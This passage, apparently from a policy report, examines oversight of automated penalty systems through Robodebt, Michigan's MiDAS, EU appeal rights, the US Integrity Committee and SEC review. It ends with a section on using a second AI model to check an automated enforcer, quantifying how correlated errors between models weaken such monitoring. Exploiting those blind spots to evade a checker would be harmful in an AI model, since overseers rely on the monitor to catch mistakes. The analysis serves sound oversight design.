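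The deception doesn't fully excuse the Ombudsman's office. It didn't use its powers to compel answers, even though the documents it received were obviously incomplete. It also didn't get its own legal advice, and it left a draft passage about legality out of its report. In April 2017 it concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the department restarted the scheme, which it had paused in January. The Royal Commission found that the inquiry "did more harm than good" because the scheme's supporters could use it to deflect criticism, according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. An overseer that hasn't examined a question should say so prominently in its report, or readers will assume it found no problem.

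Litigation ended the scheme. A court case was under way in September 2019 when the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging broke the law. Two months later, the government stopped relying on averages alone. In 2020 it agreed to repay A$751 million in unlawfully collected debts, plus A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. After the Royal Commission reported in 2023, lawyers for the victims reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

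A court approved the second settlement in June 2026. About 125,000 claimants will share the money, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), an average of A$3,800 each. They can choose a fixed payment, due by March 2027, or an individual assessment. Services Australia expects the individually assessed payments to begin in mid-2028, nine years after the averaging stopped (*New robodebt class action settlement*). The government had budgeted for A$4.8 billion in savings, but the Royal Commission estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, before the second settlement.

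### Fraud findings in Michigan

MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, began deciding unemployment fraud cases in October 2013. If a claimant's information conflicted with an employer's, the system could send out a questionnaire and treat a missing or unsatisfactory answer as evidence of fraud. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that the system had automatically added large fines and penalties, as Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* reports.

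InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that 93% of the state's unemployment fraud findings that no human had reviewed were wrong. By early 2017 the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings from the period up to August 2015 were false, and it was still reviewing others. In May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* reported that the agency had reversed 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed that year.

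Many of the people accused had no real chance to appeal. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that in 2014 the agency had failed to give them proper notice, so they couldn't appeal in time. The payments network could easily repeat this mistake by sending suspension notices to the suspended agent. The notice should go to the owner through a separate channel and identify the transaction, the rule and the evidence.

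Claimants sued the agency in 2015. The state argued that it owed them no damages. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument only in 2022, and the state then settled for $20 million. A judge approved the settlement in January 2024. It covers about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). That is at most 15% of the people the state had wrongly accused, because eligibility depended partly on when the agency first took a person's money (Michigan Public, 2022). A separate settlement in 2017 had already entitled others to reversals and, in many cases, refunds.

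### Rights to contest an automated decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to face a decision that a machine makes alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. Under the contract and consent exceptions, whoever runs the system must still let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision.

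The EU's Court of Justice extended this right in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that a score counts as a decision if lenders draw strongly on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the applicant might not get an explanation from anyone, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to.

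Article 22 protects only natural persons, though, so a self-employed florist could invoke it against the network but a florist's company couldn't. The human review may also be a formality, since the law doesn't set a minimum time for it or a rate at which reviewers must disagree with the machine.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people seriously affected by a decision made using certain high-risk AI systems. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The Act set this right to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of the rules for high-risk systems, to as late as December 2027 for the kinds of system this right covers. Until those rules apply, an operator could argue that no system yet counts as high-risk and so the right doesn't apply.

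Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the legal duties attached to an AI system depend largely on what it does and whose rights it affects. An agent that ranks job candidates, for example, is high-risk and also raises questions under Article 22. The payments network's system would probably not count as high-risk, because the Act lists credit scoring but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Even where the right to an explanation applies, it does not entitle people to a reversal. The network's contracts should therefore give every owner, including companies, a right to appeal to a person who can lift the suspension.

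### Appeals against online platforms

The most extensive appeal system for automated penalties covers social media. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), users can complain to a platform that has removed a post or suspended an account, and the platform may not use automation alone to decide the complaint. This rule is hard to enforce. In January 2026, a member of the European Parliament asked the Commission how it checks compliance (European Parliament, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, 2026).

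Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, which must be independent and charge them little or nothing. Its ruling doesn't bind the platform. Because users choose the body and platforms generally pay its fees, a body that often rules for users might attract more cases. Issuer-pays ratings create a similar incentive, but in favour of the issuer. To avoid this incentive on the payments network, the public regulator should assign the outside reviewer.

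*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that by February 2026 users had contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms had reversed about 30% of them. Outside dispute bodies handle far fewer cases. In the first half of 2025 they examined just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned 52% of the platforms' decisions, according to *In Europe DSA has been used past 2 years* (Stieffatre).

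Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. It reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them, according to Euronews (2026). Those were missed breaches rather than wrongful penalties, but the centre also disagreed with 65% of the removals platforms made under their rules on restricted goods.

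Suspended accounts are the closest match to suspended agents, but the data on them is poor. In the vast majority of these cases, platforms don't give the Centre the content it needs to review them. When a platform sent nothing, the Centre has ruled for the user by default and counted the ruling among the decisions it overturned, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. A default ruling is a sensible way to put pressure on an uncooperative platform, but it isn't evidence that the suspension was wrong. The payments network should publish default rulings separately from cases a reviewer has read.

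### Why the reversal rate isn't the error rate

People who appeal aren't a random sample of those penalised, so a 30% reversal rate doesn't mean that platforms get 30% of all their decisions wrong. In Michigan, the state auditor reported that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld, and Open Minds reported this as a "92% error rate" for the whole system. The state's own figure of 93% for unreviewed findings happens to be very close, but it describes a different group of cases.

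On the payments network, 84% of suspensions are wrong. Suppose owners appeal 1,189 of the 59,450 suspensions each day, or 2%. Even if reviewers always decide correctly, the reversal rate depends on which owners appeal.

| | Mostly honest owners appeal | Mostly offenders appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals against wrong suspensions | 1,149 | 239 |
| Appeals against correct suspensions | 40 | 950 |
| Reversal rate | 97% | 20% |

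The results in the second column could easily occur if professional fraudsters appeal every suspension automatically while small businesses give up. The operator could then truthfully announce that independent reviewers had upheld 80% of the suspensions they examined, even though the system would be just as inaccurate as before. The reversal rate would also be low if reviewers rarely disagreed with the system's decisions.

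The overseer should therefore estimate the error rate from its own random sample of suspensions and use appeals to find specific problems. Appeals can reveal a new kind of mistake within hours, and a sudden rise in reversals for one type of business is worth investigating even if the overall error rate is unknown.

### How many reviewers the payments network needs

A reviewer who handles 20 appeals in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each. With 1,189 appeals a day, the network needs about 60 reviewers on duty. It would need more if more owners appealed, and fewer if the operator adopted the stricter threshold, which cuts suspensions to 2,999 a day.

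| Share of suspensions appealed | Appeals a day | Reviewers needed | Reviewers needed with the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,189 | 60 | 3 |
| 20% | 11,890 | 595 | 30 |
| 100% | 59,450 | 2,973 | 150 |

If 20% of suspensions lead to appeals and the operator still has only 60 reviewers, the reviewers can decide 1,200 of the 11,890 new cases each day. After 30 days about 320,000 cases will be waiting, and clearing them would take almost nine months even if no more arrived. An owner at the back of the queue might well go out of business before anyone read the appeal.

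A jump from 2% to 20% is plausible. Appealing to a government agency takes a person an evening and some courage, but an AI agent could draft and file an appeal for its owner in seconds. The operator should plan for the higher figure and should not discourage appeals with a long form or a fee. It could reasonably limit repeat appeals about the same suspension.

If 2% of suspensions are appealed, even a perfect appeal system would correct at most 1,189 of the 49,950 wrong suspensions each day, or 2.4%. The Robodebt Royal Commission similarly concluded that the availability of individual review "could make no impression" on such a systemic failure.

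### Choosing a remedy

One option is to delay the penalty until a reviewer has decided the appeal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government generally stop recovering a debt while the person disputes it, and Michigan's agency said in 2017 that it would keep delaying collection during fraud appeals. Delay suits debts because they can be collected later, but on the payments network it would let offenders keep trading.

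Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the offenders do in the meantime. At 106 each, a day's wrong suspensions cost honest owners about 5.3 million. Delaying every suspension until review would be worthwhile if it prevented all of that loss and each of the 9,500 offenders did less than about 560 of extra harm while waiting. But if appealing always delayed the penalty, nearly everyone would appeal, and the network would need almost 3,000 reviewers. Delay is therefore more practical if it is limited to a smaller group, such as established agents with a clean record, and their spending is capped until the decision. Having a person approve every suspension beforehand is a different safeguard.

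Under automatic reinstatement, a suspension takes effect at once, but the agent regains access if no reviewer upholds the suspension within, say, 24 hours of an appeal. Silence then counts against the operator, rather than against the accused as it did in both Australia and Michigan, so the operator has a reason to hire enough reviewers or make fewer mistakes.

Offenders could abuse the deadline by flooding the queue with appeals. With 60 reviewers and appeals against 20% of suspensions, the network would reinstate 10,690 agents a day without review. If appealed suspensions were correct as often as suspensions overall, about 1,700 of these agents would belong to offenders. The operator could limit the damage by capping what reinstated agents may spend and continuing to review their cases. The operator should not be able to extend the deadline on its own, because it would be most tempted to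 do so when its system was making the most mistakes.

Wrongly suspended owners also need compensation for the orders they lost. At a 2% appeal rate, an operator that pays only those who appeal and win will pay for about 1,000 wrong suspensions a day, or roughly 106,000 out of 5.3 million in losses. That gives it little reason to improve the system. It should pay every owner whose suspension turns out to be wrong, whether or not they appealed.

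Paying a fixed rate for each hour of suspension would get money to owners quickly, and those with larger losses could ask for an individual assessment, much as Robodebt's victims can. Someone might register idle agents and make them look suspicious in order to collect compensation, but basing the rate on an agent's usual trade would remove most of the profit in doing so.

Group correction matters most when one fault affects many owners. Suppose the system misreads florists' Mother's Day orders and wrongly suspends 5,000 of their agents. If 2% of the owners appeal, 60 reviewers will share 100 cases, an average of fewer than two each. Every reviewer could reach the right decision without anyone noticing the pattern, and the other 4,900 agents would stay suspended.

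To prevent this, reviewers should record why they reversed each suspension, and software should group similar reversals. Once ten reversals in a day share a cause, for example, the operator should have to find every suspension with that cause in its log and rerun those cases with the fault corrected. This is slower than reinstating everyone in the group, but reinstating everyone would also let back in any fraudster who had posed as a florist. The operator should tell the affected owners what happened, lift any suspension that the rerun does not support, and pay compensation without waiting for a claim.

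The operator may deny that the cases share a fault, as the Australian department did when it treated each tribunal ruling as a decision about one person. The overseer should therefore have the power to order a group correction, subject to a quick appeal by the operator. When reviewers settle a new point about the rules, they should publish their reasons, with the owner's name removed, so that other owners can cite the decision.

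## Checking the overseer

The payments network's overseer can now draw its own samples, plant test cases and order the operator to correct thousands of suspensions at once. Its staff could misuse these powers or fail to use them. They might skip difficult cases, ignore complaints about a colleague, or round the false alarm rate down because they are tired of arguing with the operator. An owner who suspects this needs to be able to report it to someone who has enough power to investigate, but not enough to silence an overseer that is doing its job.

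The Integrity Committee is responsible for holding US inspectors general to account. Its record is poor enough that House Republicans want to abolish it, along with the council it belongs to.

### How a complaint moves through the Integrity Committee

Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Inspectors General* puts the committee's membership at six. The chair of the inspectors general's council appoints the four who are inspectors general, and one of those four leads the committee for two years. A complaint goes through five steps:

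1. Anyone can complain through a web form or by email. A programme manager decides whether the complaint concerns someone the committee covers, mainly inspectors general and their senior staff.
2. If it does, the manager opens a case. The Justice Department can take it over if it may involve a crime, and the Office of Special Counsel if it concerns retaliation or other forbidden treatment of employees.
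3. The members, who meet about every three weeks, close the case, ask for more information or order an investigation.
4. Another inspector general's office investigates and writes a report, and the accused official has ten days to respond.
5. The members decide what the evidence proves and report to whoever appointed the official.

The Congressional Research Service calculates that the process should take at most 217 days without extensions, including the 150 days the law allows for the investigation. The committee has three full-time staff and a lawyer on loan, and its 2025 budget was $1.3 million.

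### What GAO found

Four House Republicans asked GAO to examine the committee, and its report came out in May 2026. It covers October 2020 to March 2025.

| Stage | Number | Share of complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 16,245 | 100% |
| Cases opened | 460 | 2.8% |
| Investigations completed | 15 | 0.09% |

One completed investigation for every 1,083 complaints may suggest neglect but doesn't prove it. Anyone can fill in the web form, while the committee has authority over only a small group of senior officials. Other bodies take some of the cases, and an investigation that began in 2024 may not have finished by March 2025. The ratio would be about right if nearly all the complaints were misdirected or baseless, but far too low if one in ten was sound.

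To find out how many complaints the staff wrongly rejected, someone would have to read a random sample of the rejected ones. GAO took its random sample from the 460 cases, so it tested none of the 15,785 complaints that never became cases. If a reader checked 299 of those at random and found no mistakes, the committee could say with 95% confidence that its staff had wrongly rejected fewer than 1%. Even 1% would be about 158 complaints, ten times the number of completed investigations.

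GAO did find a good reason to run such a check. The committee's standards require a lawyer to confirm that a complaint is frivolous before staff drop it. In January 2021 the committee's chair left this decision to the programme manager alone, and nobody recorded the change. Officials told GAO that meeting agendas include some information about frivolous complaints, so members can ask for more. The programme manager may have judged every complaint correctly, but in practice could dismiss one without anyone else reading it, so nobody was in a position to notice a mistake. At the defence and agriculture departments, which GAO used for comparison, managers also review complaints about senior officials.

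Only about 24% of the cases met every time limit for opening and review. A case failed for even a small lapse, such as a closing letter sent more than seven days after the meeting, or a lawyer briefing the members orally instead of in writing a week ahead. Other lapses were outside the committee's control, because the Justice Department or the Office of Special Counsel often took more than seven working days to decide whether to claim a case.

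GAO chose five completed investigations to examine. They took between 427 and 1,246 days. The investigating offices did not send 37 of the 90 monthly updates they owed the committee, and the committee did not send 10 of the 73 it owed Congress. In four of the five investigations, the committee's final report departed from the investigators' conclusions or left some of them out, without properly explaining why. The committee rejected findings of misconduct in two investigations, but in another it declared an allegation fully proven that the investigators had upheld only in part.

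| Finding | Evidence | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 24% of cases met every time limit | Random sample of 79 cases | All cases, within about ten percentage points |
| No second review of frivolous complaints | Interviews with officials | The committee's practice since January 2021 |
| Investigations took 427 to 1,246 days | Five investigations that GAO picked | Those five |
| Final reports left differences unexplained | Four of the same five | Those four |

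All five investigations that GAO examined broke the time limit, but GAO picked them for variety rather than at random, which makes it harder to generalise to all 15 than the small sample size does. If only eight of the 15 had overrun, a random five would all be late about 2% of the time, so the same result from a random sample would have been strong evidence that more than eight overran. GAO's figures show that at least a third of the investigations broke the limit, but not whether the other ten did.

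Officials blamed the delays on having too few inspectors general who were willing to lend investigators. This is plausible, since an office gains little by investigating a colleague. The council accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, which include restoring the second review, supervising investigations more closely and explaining any departure from the investigators' conclusions.

### Two readings of the same record

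James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, called the council a "bureaucratic mess" that had lost the trust of Congress and the public. Clay Higgins, who introduced the bill to abolish it, accused the Integrity Committee of partisan bias and of unlawfully expanding its jurisdiction. Both statements appear in the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026). The charge of bias stems from one case in particular. The Daily Signal's *Who's Watching the Watchdogs?* describes allegations from 2024 that the Integrity Committee was selectively investigating Joseph Cuffari, whom President Trump had appointed as inspector general for homeland security, after Cuffari criticised the Biden administration's border policies.

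If true, this would be a grave fault, because the committee would be working for the government by going after its critics. GAO didn't test for political bias, and 15 completed investigations are too few to reveal a pattern. A fairer test would be to show outsiders similar complaints against appointees of each party's presidents, with the names hidden, and ask which ones deserved an investigation. The charge of secrecy has much better support in the unrecorded rule change and the unexplained conclusions.

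The critics also overstated GAO's findings. The House Oversight Committee (2026) referred to "the five investigations completed" in the period in its letter to the council's chair, Cheryl Mason, but 15 were completed. The Daily Signal wrote that the council had discarded complaints that should be investigated, but GAO found only that the council could have done so without anyone knowing.

Opponents of the bill object mainly that it would move most of the council's work to the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which makes many of the spending and grant decisions that inspectors general audit. POGO's *Opposition to the Restoring Integrity and Efficiency to Inspector General Oversight Act* (2026) gives the example of an inspector general who investigates whether the budget office unlawfully withheld money. At the same time, the budget office could be setting priorities for inspectors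 general and settling their disputes over who investigates what.

The budget office has already disrupted the council by withholding its money. *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026), from the ethics watchdog CREW and allied groups, says the council had over $27 million in its account when the office blocked the money in autumn 2025. The council closed for 48 days, the Integrity Committee stopped work, and more than two dozen websites and hotlines that the council hosted for inspectors general went offline. Since January 2026 the budget office has released the money a quarter at a time, which makes it hard to plan an investigation that might last a year.

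Few people defend the Integrity Committee as it is. POGO published a report in 2022 on how to reform it. In a letter published by POGO (2026), fifteen former inspectors general, two of whom had only served as acting ones, opposed the bill but agreed that the system could improve. Three of the fifteen had chaired the council, so they were partly defending their own work. Mason, whom critics consider too close to the President, told GAO that a way to hold inspectors general to account was "critical".

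### Where the bill stands

Higgins introduced the bill on 16 July 2026, and the House Oversight Committee approved it six days later. By 24 September the full House had not scheduled a vote, according to American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

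The bill's text changed before the committee approved it. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Business Meeting* (2026), a staff summary from 17 July, gave the job of setting inspection standards to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO and works for Congress. Comer (2026), in *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9725*, gave it to the budget office's director instead, and the committee described the bill it approved in the same way. Comer's text also abolishes every council function it doesn't reassign, and it assigns nobody to handle complaints against inspectors general.

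The Integrity Committee matters most when an inspector general is negligent or too friendly and the President would rather keep that person. A President can already dismiss an inspector general who causes trouble. Without the committee, people could still complain to the President, an agency head, the Justice Department, the Office of Special Counsel or Congress, but the President might never receive an independent finding that called for an answer.

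### How a check can weaken an overseer

Someone who wants to weaken an overseer can use its real faults as a justification. The Integrity Committee is slow, so abolishing it can look like a reform. Slow inquiries also do harm. An inspector general who waits 1,246 days for a result spends more than three years under suspicion, and agencies may take their reports less seriously.

Staff cuts can cause the faults that are later used to justify abolishing an oversight body. According to CREW, the committee's chair has attributed delays to inspectors general losing staff as agencies shrank. Those losses can't excuse most of what GAO found, because the period it studied ended in March 2025, before most of the cuts could have had much effect, but they could easily make the next audit's findings worse.

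Outsiders can judge a proposal to change an overseer, without guessing at anyone's motives, by comparing the remedy with the fault. If staff dismiss complaints without a second review, the obvious remedy is to add a second reviewer. If investigations are delayed because they depend on volunteers, the overseer could have its own investigators. Anyone who proposes closing the overseer, or giving its work to someone it helps to watch, should have to explain why a smaller change would fail.

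### The SEC's private review of PCAOB findings

The SEC can change what the public reads in the PCAOB's reports, a power the Integrity Committee lacks over inspectors general. If the board won't drop a finding, the audit firm can take it to the SEC, and the disputed part normally stays out of the published report until the SEC decides. The firm can also contest a ruling that it didn't fix a quality control flaw in time, which keeps the criticism secret for longer.

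A review before publication helps because inspectors make mistakes, and a correction a year later won't bring back clients who left because of a false finding. But the SEC conducts the review in private. A reader might notice that part of a report is missing during the review. If the SEC then removes a finding, the final version need not show that the finding existed.

Only the firm can ask for a review. An investor who suspects that the board was too lenient can't ask the SEC to restore a finding, and probably doesn't know there was one. The reviewer's mistakes therefore matter mostly when they favor the firm.

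Suppose the payments network's operator could contest the overseer's findings in this way. The overseer drafts 100 findings, of which 90 are right, and the operator contests them all. If the reviewer decides nine out of ten correctly, nine of the ten wrong findings are removed, but so are nine of the 90 right ones. Of the 82 that remain, about 99% are right, up from 90% in the draft. But the number of reported faults has fallen by 18%, even though the operator's system has not improved.

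Private review therefore adds a third unknown to the earlier formula for the reported rate of faults:

*reported rate* = *true rate* × *share of faults that the checker catches* × *share of findings that survive review*

Outsiders can't estimate the last share without seeing the drafts, which is one reason the argument over EY's 2025 results has lasted so long. On the payments network, the reviewer should publish how many findings the operator contested, how many changed and why. It can leave out owners' names and any detail that would help a fraudster.

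### Where the chain ends

If the SEC can mishandle a review, someone has to check the SEC, and someone has to check that checker too. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up this problem in his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* The question goes back to the Roman poet Juvenal, who mocked the idea of posting guards over an unfaithful wife because she would seduce the guards first.

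Hurwicz shared the prize for work on mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a result the designer wants. A theorist usually describes an institution as a game with a list of permitted moves. Real players can also lie, bribe or ignore the rules, so the designer needs guardians who make such moves unprofitable. But the guardians are players too, and can make moves that aren't permitted. On the payments network, the overseer's head is permitted only to inspect and report, but nothing physically prevents them from hinting to the operator that they would welcome a well-paid job next year. A second set of guardians watching the first could be open to the same offer.

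Hurwicz suggested that the chain can end with people who enforce the rules because they believe in them and who have enough power to do so. A designer can't count on finding such people, but can make it easier for them to act, for example by protecting staff who report wrongdoing and letting them take evidence outside the organisation.

Each body added to check the one below it is further from the actual suspensions and depends more on what that body chooses to report. However long the chain is, the last body has nobody above it. Cost does not rule out an endless chain, because if the network's overseer costs 20 million a year and each further body costs a tenth of the one it checks, the whole chain would cost only about 22.2 million a year.

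The alternative is for several bodies that answer to different people to watch the overseer and one another. None of them needs authority over the rest, provided that each can find out what the others are doing and publish it. Courts, legislatures and the press belong in this arrangement because their powers come from different sources. A court can force people to hand over documents, but usually only after someone sues. A legislature can change the law, but its majority may be protecting an ally. A newspaper can publish within a day, but it can't force anyone to act.

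Several bodies provided overlapping oversight after the President dismissed inspectors general in 2025. A judge ruled that he had broken the law, senators from his own party pressed the budget office to release the council's money, and GAO kept auditing the Integrity Committee. But the dismissed officials didn't get their jobs back. Overlapping bodies are better at exposing a wrong than at reversing it, so at least one of them needs the power to give binding orders.

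### When overlapping overseers fail together

Several of the bodies may depend on one person, so counting them can be misleading. The Integrity Committee draws members from several agencies. CIGIE's page *Integrity Committee* lists inspectors general from the health department, the agriculture department, the Small Business Administration and the Farm Credit Administration, but the President appoints the first three. The council's chair chooses all four for the committee and can also be a presidential appointee, as Mason is. When the committee upholds a complaint against an inspector general whom the President appointed, its report goes to the President.

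A rough calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose the payments network's overseer hides a serious error, and each of three bodies that could expose it stays silent 30% of the time. If they act independently, all three stay silent only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). Now suppose that one official appoints all three, wants silence 20% of the time, and is always obeyed. The rest of the time, each body independently stays silent 12.5% of the time. Each body's overall rate is still 30%, but all three now stay silent about 20% of the time.

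| Number of bodies | All silent, if independent | All silent, with one appointing power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20% |

Even a hundred bodies would still all be silent 20% of the time if they answered to the same official. Replacing one of the three with a body that answers to someone else would cut that figure to about 6%.

Shared data causes the same failure even when everyone is honest. The ombudsman who examined Robodebt, for example, relied on incomplete documents from the department that ran it. On the payments network, the overseer, the assessors and the regulator might all work from the operator's log. If the operator slows some agents' payments without recording it, all three will miss it. At least one body should therefore collect evidence elsewhere, for instance by comparing payment times in owners' bank records.

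When several bodies could investigate the overseer, each can also assume that another will, and an honest overseer may lose time answering the same question from all of them. The network's rules should name one body that must respond first and let the others step in if it misses a deadline. The bodies can share the overseer's answers as long as each remains free to ask for the underlying records.

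### Minimum rights over the payments network's overseer

The public regulator shouldn't be the main reviewing body for the payments network, because it nominates the overseer's head and would be judging its own choice. An audit office that works for the legislature, as GAO does, would be a better fit. The network's contracts would have to give it access, and it would need at least six rights:

- **Its own access to the evidence.** It should be able to read the operator's log and receive the hourly fingerprints directly, without asking the overseer.
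- **Repeat reviews.** It should redo a random 100 of every 1,000 case reviews by the overseer, which takes about 50 hours. If the overseer had decided 5% of them wrongly, the repeats would miss every mistake less than 1% of the time.
- **Checks on dismissed complaints.** It should read a random sample of the complaints that the overseer rejected, and send in some planted ones that deserve an investigation. Two people should read every complaint about the overseer's own staff.
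- **Drafts as well as final reports.** It should see every finding that changed before publication, who asked for the change and why, and it should publish the totals.
- **A deadline with a consequence.** If it hasn't finished an inquiry into the overseer within 30 days, it should have to announce this and pass the file to a second body.
- **Freedom to publish.** Nobody else should be able to delay its reports, though the overseer should get a few days to add a reply.

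The 30-day limit is strict because wrong suspensions continue while a complaint is investigated. If someone complains that the overseer is hiding the true false alarm rate, the system will make about 1.5 million more wrong suspensions during a 30-day investigation. In 427 days, the length of the shortest of the five investigations that GAO reviewed, it would make more than 21 million. Some complicated bribery cases will need longer, and the second body can then decide whether the delay is reasonable.

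The reviewing body should not be able to rewrite the overseer's findings, cut its budget or dismiss its head. If it finds misconduct, it should publish the evidence and ask for removal under the network's usual rules, so that the outside tribunal can still reverse the decision. This will sometimes keep a bad overseer in office for several more months, but it also prevents the operator from getting rid of a good one by winning over a single body.

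The audit office will have weaknesses too, and the same legislative majority may have influenced who heads both it and the regulator. A minority of legislators, perhaps a quarter, should therefore be able to order a review of the office. The office should also publish its repeat reviews, with the owners' names removed, so that journalists, researchers and the council of agent owners can redo them.

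## Using AI to check the automated enforcer

Inspections and appeals both need people to read cases, but the payments network produces far more cases than people can read. Reviewing every suspension would take about 620 people. The system also lets through about 9.94 million transactions a day, including 500 breaches, and reading them all would take about 20,700 people even at one minute each. A second AI system, the checker, could read everything on the same day.

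Besides handling volume, a checker can help people find mistakes that are hard to spot. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, expect people to rely more on AI oversight as models improve, because the remaining mistakes get harder to find. The enforcer could send people the cases it is unsure about, but *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) points out that this misses every case where a model is wrong and certain. A different model may reach another answer on such a case, and people can then review the cases where the two models disagree.

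An AI checker may make the same mistakes as the enforcer, because developers often train their models on similar data with similar methods. If one model classifies a florist's Mother's Day orders as fraud, another may well do the same.

### What shared mistakes cost

Suppose the enforcer and the checker each miss a share *p* of breaches. Correlated error is the tendency of two checkers to fail on the same cases, and the correlation *r* measures it. At *r* = 0 a miss by one tells you nothing about the other, and at *r* = 1 they miss exactly the same breaches. By the definition of correlation, *r* is the share that both miss, minus *p*², divided by *p*(1 − *p*). Rearranged, the share of breaches that both miss is:

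*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

On the payments network, *p* is 5%, so the enforcer alone misses 500 of the day's 10,000 breaches. An independent checker would cut that to 25, but a checker with a correlation of *r* = 0.5 would cut it only to about 262. Each 0.1 increase in *r* means another 47 or 48 missed breaches a day.

The same formula works for false alarms, with the false alarm rate in place of *p*. False alarms matter more here because the network has about 100 wrong suspensions for every missed breach. The result depends on how the operator combines the two verdicts. The table assumes that the checker is as accurate as the enforcer and that *r* is the same for both kinds of mistake, which may not be true.

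| Rule for suspending | *r* | Correct suspensions a day | Wrong suspensions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer alone | – | 9,500 | 49,950 |
| Either system flags the transaction | 0 | 9,975 | 99,650 |
| Either system flags the transaction | 0.5 | 9,738 | 74,800 |
| Both systems flag the transaction | 0 | 9,025 | 250 |
| Both systems flag the transaction | 0.5 | 9,262 | 25,100 |

At *r* = 0.5, using the checker to catch more breaches adds 238 correct suspensions and almost 25,000 wrong ones. Requiring both systems to agree works much better, because it halves the wrong suspensions and loses only 238 correct ones. The size of this benefit depends on *r*. With an independent checker, requiring agreement would nearly eliminate wrong suspensions, the network's worst problem, and 97% of suspensions would be right, compared with 27% at *r* = 0.5.

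### How often models fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more on their mistakes if they came from the same company or were more accurate. Using a different measure, Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy, compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

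Two papers from 2026 estimate the *r* in the formula, which differs from both of these measures. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer that most of 100 people had given counted as right. Across 1,000 sentence pairs, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

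A group of *n* models with average correlation *r* is equivalent to roughly *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent models. For Kohli's nine, that is about 2.2, and adding more similarly correlated models could not raise it above 1 ÷ *r*, or about 2.6. Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the result, because on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

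Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. (The formula above gives 7.4 if each model is wrong 8% of the time.) The correlation estimate comes from 400 pairs, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.68.

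The next table applies these correlations to the payments network. It includes *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI models to check labels on products sold online.

| Pair of models | *r* | Breaches that both miss a day |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 25 |
| Different families, product labels (*SynthAVE*) | 0.34 | 186 |
| Average pair in Kohli's panel | 0.39 | 210 |
| Same family, product labels (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 277 |
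| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 291 |

None of these tasks is fraud detection, so *r* for the network could be quite different. But none of this evidence supports assuming *r* = 0, and 0.5 looks like a reasonable guess until the overseer measures it.

The overseer can measure *r*, the correlation between the two systems' misses, by running 1,000 planted breaches through both. Each should miss about 50. If both systems miss the same 26 breaches, *r* is about 0.5, though with so few shared misses the true value could be from about 0.3 to 0.7.

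### When a model grades a similar model

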